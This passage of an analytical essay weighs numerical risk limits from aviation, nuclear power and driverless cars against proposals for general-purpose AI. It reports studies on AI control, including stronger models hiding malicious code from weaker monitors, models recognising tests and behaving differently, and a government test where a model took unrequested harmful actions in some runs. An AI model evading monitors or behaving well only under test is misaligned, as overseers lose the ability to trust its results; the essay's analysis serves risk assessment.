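so human driving causes about 3 deaths per 10 million hours. This is more than 300 times the aviation limit of one in a billion. It is only about three times the one in 10 million that British regulators allowed for all of an aircraft's system failures together, which is the fairer comparison, because the death rate covers every way a car can kill someone. The comparison still flatters cars a little, since one aircraft accident can kill hundreds of people.

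Replacing the driver also changes what counts as a system failure. The FAA leaves pilots' mistakes out of its calculations. A driverless car has no human driver, so misjudging a gap in traffic counts as an equipment failure.

The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022, or about 4 per 10 million hours. A driverless car that matched the human rate in 2013 and kept the same rate would have been about 19 percent below the human rate in 2022.

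At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's whole record is about 9 million hours. For a type of failure that had never occurred in that time, the record would support an upper limit of about one failure in 3 million hours. That is enough for what aviation calls a major condition, but not for a hazardous one, which needs 30 million hours. A limit of one in a billion would need 3 billion hours, or 90 billion miles, which would take Waymo about 450 years at its current pace. All American motorists together drive that far in ten days, but a company could collect that mileage only by first putting its system in most of the country's cars.

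### Where the first failure is intolerable

Waymo's mileage shows that its cars injure people much less often than human drivers do on city streets in a few warm places. Waymo could learn this because a typical crash hurts a few people at most, and the company can correct the software and continue operating. Kalra and Paddock recommended this sort of approach, with pilot projects and regulations that change as the evidence comes in.

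People tolerate few failures even on the roads. Teoh and colleagues note that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that in 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Each crash was enough to shut down a driverless programme.

Counting failures is not a usable way to measure the failure rate of a system that kills 200 people each time it fails. Measuring the rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 failures, and so about 19,000 deaths. The only acceptable evidence would be a record with no failures, and the upper limit this could place on the failure rate would depend entirely on the length of the record.

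Adding more cars does not always lengthen the operating record. Two cars on different streets give two separate chances to observe an ordinary driving mistake. But for a failure that could disable every car at once, such as a bad update, the whole fleet provides only one chance at a time, so exposure has to be measured in years of service instead of miles. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Even if no such failure had occurred since then, six years of service would show only that it happens less than once every two years.

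## Numerical risk limits proposed for general-purpose AI

Nobody would survive to record a failure that wiped out humanity, so any limit on its probability would have to be based entirely on calculation. Several researchers have proposed such limits, or ways of calculating the risk, for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and software agents that can attempt almost any task.

### Russell's limit on extinction

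Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion (quoted in Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). He doesn't give a period for the extinction figure, but the comparison only makes sense if it is also per year.

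Russell's starting point of one in ten million is questionable. The NRC's goal for core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is a thousand times more lenient. One in ten million is closer to the limits that some regulators set for large radioactive releases. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports Russell saying that European plants have to meet one in ten million, while Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives Russell's example as one in a million. If he had started from the American goal and made it 10 to 100 times stricter, his limit on extinction would be between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

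The factor of 10 to 100 is also a judgment. With 8 billion people alive, a yearly chance of extinction of one in 100 million amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. Each person's risk would be 50 times below the NRC's objective for prompt death near a reactor, but that comparison leaves out everyone who might have been born later. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the loss would include all human life until the sun burns out. A limit that counted those lives would have to be far lower, and there is no agreed way to count them.

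Russell has given different figures for how far AI exceeds his limit. He told Whitworth that today's systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a present risk of about one in 1,000. In New Delhi he said 10 million to 50 million times, which implies a risk of 10 to 50 percent if the limit is one in 100 million. Whitworth also lists estimates of 10 percent from Google's Sundar Pichai, 20 percent from Elon Musk and 25 percent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but gives no time period for any of them, so they are hard to compare with a yearly limit.

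*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports one estimate that does specify a time period. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. The table compares that estimate, and some much lower ones, with Russell's limits.

| Believed chance of extinction | Per year, roughly | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in a billion |
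|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent in ten years | 1 in 100 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 1 percent in ten years | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 percent in a hundred years | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million in a hundred years | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 10 |

Even if the chance of extinction from AI were only 1 percent per century, it would be 10,000 times the more lenient limit. Hubinger's estimate is about 1,000 times even a limit of one in 100,000, which is derived from the American reactor goal. A very rough estimate is therefore enough to show that a system exceeds a strict limit, but showing that it meets the limit takes a very good one.

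The proposed limits depend on meaningful risk estimates. Benthall objects that the hazard being estimated is identified only as "AI", a term too imprecise for discussing extinction. Sarah Erfani, who sat on the same panel as Russell in New Delhi, told Mint that she doesn't expect "doom and gloom in the next five years".

### A calculated chance of losing control

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues ask for a calculation of the probability that a superhuman AI escapes human control, but they don't propose a limit on it. They call this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, who is said to have approved the first nuclear test because the chance of igniting the atmosphere was tiny.

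They call the story apocryphal and give the chance as less than three in 100,000. A Guardian report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives slightly less than one in three million, about 90 times lower. Neither figure explains why the physicists were confident. A 1946 Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that burning nitrogen would always lose more energy as radiation than it released. The physicists had a mechanism they could check with known physics, and nobody has an equivalent for an AI system.

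Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the risk themselves. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'" and reports that he puts the likelihood of highly advanced AI threatening humanity at 90 percent. Engels and colleagues cite others, such as Yann LeCun, who consider the risk of losing control negligible. The gap between these views suggests that they are opinions, since a shared method of calculation would probably have narrowed it.

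Engels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system. They had weaker AI models try to catch stronger ones in four simulated games, including one in which the stronger model hides a malicious function in a program. They then estimated how often the weaker model would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale. The estimates ranged from 9.4 to 51.7 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the games are simplified, and propose basing estimates of the chance of losing control on success rates in more realistic ones.

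They also consider what happens when companies take the gamble repeatedly. If each new system has a probability *p* of escaping, and a new one arrives every τ years, the chance of still being in control after *t* years is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

With a new system every six months, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after about 34 years if *p* is 1 percent, and after about three years if *p* is 10 percent. To meet Russell's more lenient limit at the same pace, each system would need a *p* below one in 200 million.

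The formula treats the risk from each new system as independent. But someone might put that risk at 10 percent because they are 90 percent sure that the method of control is sound and would work every time. The chance of keeping control would then be 90 percent after one system and still 90 percent after twenty, while the formula gives 12 percent after twenty. The same distinction came up for flight software, between a program that fails at some rate and one that may have no dangerous fault at all. A company that published a Compton constant would have to explain whether it meant the chance of failure with each new system or the chance that its method of control is unsound.

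### Thresholds for risk and for capability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make a more cautious proposal. They distinguish between three kinds of limit:

- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, as the aviation and reactor targets do.
- A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as give useful help with a biological weapon, that triggers extra safety measures.
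- A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

They would use compute only to pick out models for closer scrutiny. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on capability, because it is much easier to measure than risk.

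An invented example shows how the second step could work. Suppose that ten groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, and that a certain model would double that chance. The model would add a risk of one in 1,000 per year. If a regulator allowed an increase of one in 10,000 per year, a company could release the model only with safeguards that stopped nine of the ten groups from using it. With a hundred groups, the safeguards would have to stop 99, and with one group, the model would need no safeguards. The safeguards required therefore depend heavily on the number of groups, which an intelligence agency may be able to estimate but an AI company probably can't.

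Koessler and colleagues don't propose a numerical limit, and limits in other industries vary too widely to offer much guidance. They cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry.

A numerical risk limit also needs a defined scope. A limit covering fewer scenarios should be stricter, because each scenario contributes only part of the total risk. American rocket launches once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast, and now have one limit of 100 in a million for all three. Russell's figure, as Whitworth reports it, does not specify a scope. If it applied to each system and companies released a hundred systems a year, the total allowed risk would be a hundred times higher than if it applied to all AI together.

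### What developers and rules used in late 2026

Large AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. It responded by limiting the full capability to a small group of testers, according to Axios. This approach resembles aviation's software assurance levels, but those are backed by decades of service experience.

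In 2024, Koessler and colleagues criticised companies for setting thresholds based on whether a capability could cause great harm, without asking how likely that harm was. They thought this could make the thresholds too strict, because other things may prevent the harm, such as malicious people lacking access to the model or society improving its defences.

Some companies rate likelihood in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's system card of September 2026, a report on a model's tests and risks, uses ratings such as "low". The FAA also uses words, but it defines each with a number, so engineers know that "remote" means one in 100,000 per flight hour. Without a number, "low" could mean one in 100 or one in 100 million. Hubinger's 10 percent estimate covers all AI over ten years, while a system card covers one model now, so the estimate does not contradict a "low" rating from his employer.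 But readers can't tell how much of that 10 percent the company assigns to the model.

Also in September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can include a numerical target but doesn't have to. British industry has long used safety cases, sometimes with bad results. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

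The European Union has a code of practice that AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to define in advance their criteria for accepting a risk. These criteria normally include tiers based on what a model can do, and companies may add estimates of risk. As with the NRC's new rule for reactors, each company proposes its own criteria, so two companies can follow the code while accepting quite different risks.

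### Risk assessment in bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a method and a workbook for producing the risk estimates that such limits require. Assessors start from a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and trace how each could lead to harm as its effects spread through society. They then place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in bands, typically an order of magnitude wide, record their reasons, and combine the results in a report card.

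This resembles a reactor study's event trees, but with far less data behind each branch. Bands are a sensible response, although the uncertainty multiplies with each step. If a scenario has three steps and assessors can only place each probability within a tenfold range, the result could fall anywhere in a thousandfold range. By comparison, the uncertainty ranges in the NRC's recent study of an American plant were at most about fourteenfold.

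An estimate that spans a thousandfold range can still be useful. If a scenario has a probability between one in 100 and one in 100,000 per year, the whole range exceeds Russell's limit. Wisakanto and colleagues think proof would give the most dependable assurances, and they present their method as an improvement on selective tests and unstated assumptions when no proof is available.

### What the calculation lacks

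Engineers can multiply component failure rates for an aircraft or a reactor because they know a good deal about the parts, the connections and the conditions of use. They lack most of this knowledge about general-purpose AI.

An aircraft has few enough functions that engineers can list them and the ways each could fail. A general-purpose model has no such list, because people keep finding new things to do with it. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell says that people may understand a superintelligence's methods no better than chimpanzees understand nuclear weapons. If he is right, every fault tree people could draw would omit the most dangerous failures, and no probability calculated from one could show that a system meets his proposed limit.

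Koessler and colleagues note that there is little data from past incidents, so estimates have to come from models and expert judgment, which are less reliable. They suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, much as reactor analysts count pump failures because meltdowns are too rare. Past data is more useful for some risks than others. Criminals attacked computer networks long before they had AI, so analysts can estimate how much AI increases these attacks, but there is no earlier rate for an AI escaping human control.

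A company can combine several safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its outputs and monitoring its actions. These may not fail independently, because a monitor built from a similar model could share its blind spots. A hydraulic pump can't exploit weaknesses in its backup, but Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system can discover and exploit failure modes that nobody knew about. If a filter misses one harmful action in 1,000, and a system or a person using it makes a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent.

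The runway network in the FAA-sponsored study had only one task, and it still performed much worse in the dark. A general-purpose model has no fixed operating environment. The same model may answer a pupil's questions in one place and operate a company's computers in another. Its risk also depends on things outside the developer's control, including how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know how customers use their models while governments have intelligence on attackers, so neither has all the relevant information.

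Test evidence assumes that a system stays the same between test and use, but developers retrain models, release new versions and change the tools that models can use. Wisakanto and colleagues add that, in advanced cases, an AI system might modify itself. Under Littlewood's cautious rule for repaired software, each change would reset the count of failure-free hours to zero.

A valve can't detect that it is being tested, but some AI models can, and they might behave differently because of it, so their test results may not represent their behaviour in use. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If such a model would recognise every test, a million clean results would leave that 1 percent unchanged, because the model would have passed either way. The assessor could therefore never justify a risk estimate much below 1 percent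 of the risk that such a model would pose in use. Tests that a model can't distinguish from real work would solve this, but it is hard to be sure that a test meets that condition.

Other industries lack some of these inputs too. Reactor analysts have no good base rate for a large tsunami, and pilots are not independent of the alarms that distract them. General-purpose AI is unusual in that all six inputs are weak at once, so no part of the calculation is reliable enough to compensate for the others.

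### From test runs to hours of use

Testers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on two OpenAI models that it had tested in a simulation with their cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the newer model took a serious, unrequested harmful action in 29.2 percent of runs, and the older one did so in 6.3 percent.

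These are alarming figures, but they are shares of test runs, and can't be converted to a rate per hour by dividing by the length of a run. Testers normally build scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, because they could watch ordinary work for years without seeing one. To get a rate for real use, an analyst would need

serious actions per hour = opportunities per hour × chance of acting on one × chance that the safeguards fail

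The test measures only the middle term, and only for the scenarios in the test. If a similar opportunity came up once in 10,000 hours and the safeguards missed one attempt in ten, the newer model would take such an action about once in 340,000 hours, which would meet aviation's limit for a major failure condition. If the opportunity came up once in ten million hours and the safeguards missed one attempt in 1,000, the rate would be once in 34 billion hours, which would meet the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The same test result is therefore consistent with rates that differ by a factor of 100,000.

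The comparison between the models is more reliable, for the same reason that reactor studies are better at comparing designs than at estimating total risk. In the same kind of test, the newer model acted 4.6 times as often as the older one. This ratio is still ambiguous because the figures count completed actions, and a more skilled model might complete more of them without being more inclined to try.

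A high share can also be evidence against a claim. If a developer said that the newer model would take such an action in fewer than one in 1,000 cases where it had the opportunity and no safeguards were in place, the test would be very strong evidence against that claim. A test in which the model never took the action would support the claim much more weakly, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

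### What each side would accept

The best argument for numbers is that people can challenge them. In the example of the ten groups, an intelligence officer could object that there are fifty, and everyone could see how the estimate changes. A rating of "low" contains no figure to correct. Koessler and colleagues add that choosing a limit in advance prevents a company from seeing the estimate first and then deciding that the risk is acceptable.

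A limit can also put the burden of proof on the developer. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, Russell wrote that developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators before release, as the makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do. He gave no numerical limit there, and the burden of proof doesn't strictly require one. For software, the FAA places that burden on manufacturers without asking for a failure rate.

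One objection to numerical limits is that a number without a model behind it looks more certain than it is. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, with "an added veneer of plausibility". Meserve had the same concern about reactors, where analysts at least have pump records to constrain their estimates. A general-purpose AI company that needed to lower its estimate from one in 1,000 to one in 100 million could do so by adding two or three safeguards to the calculation and assuming they were independent.

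I would expect the two sides to disagree less about evidence than about limits.

Russell asks for proof that a system will never do specific things, such as copy itself, break into other computers or reveal state secrets. He accepts that such proofs would be necessary but not sufficient for safety. Tegmark wants several companies to calculate the chance of losing control by an agreed method. Their agreement would be weak evidence if they all made the same mistaken assumption, as the students did when writing programs for Knight and Leveson's experiment. Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates more weight as the methods improve, and suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of a scenario so that no one person can steer the overall estimate.

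A sceptic such as Benthall would first need a precise description of the hazard, and would then probably be most persuaded by a method that correctly predicts smaller failures. A company could state in advance how many serious unrequested actions it expects per million hours of use, let outsiders examine the records, and publish the actual count. If customers used a model for a million hours a day, the 300,000 failure-free hours that support a limit of one failure per 100,000 hours would take about seven hours to collect, provided someone could detect the failures.

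Such a test would provide very little direct evidence about extinction, but it would show whether the company's estimates were accurate. Boeing's prediction for the 787's battery cells was wrong by a factor of 385, and an AI company that missed by that much on common failures could not credibly quote odds of one in 100 million for the rarest ones.
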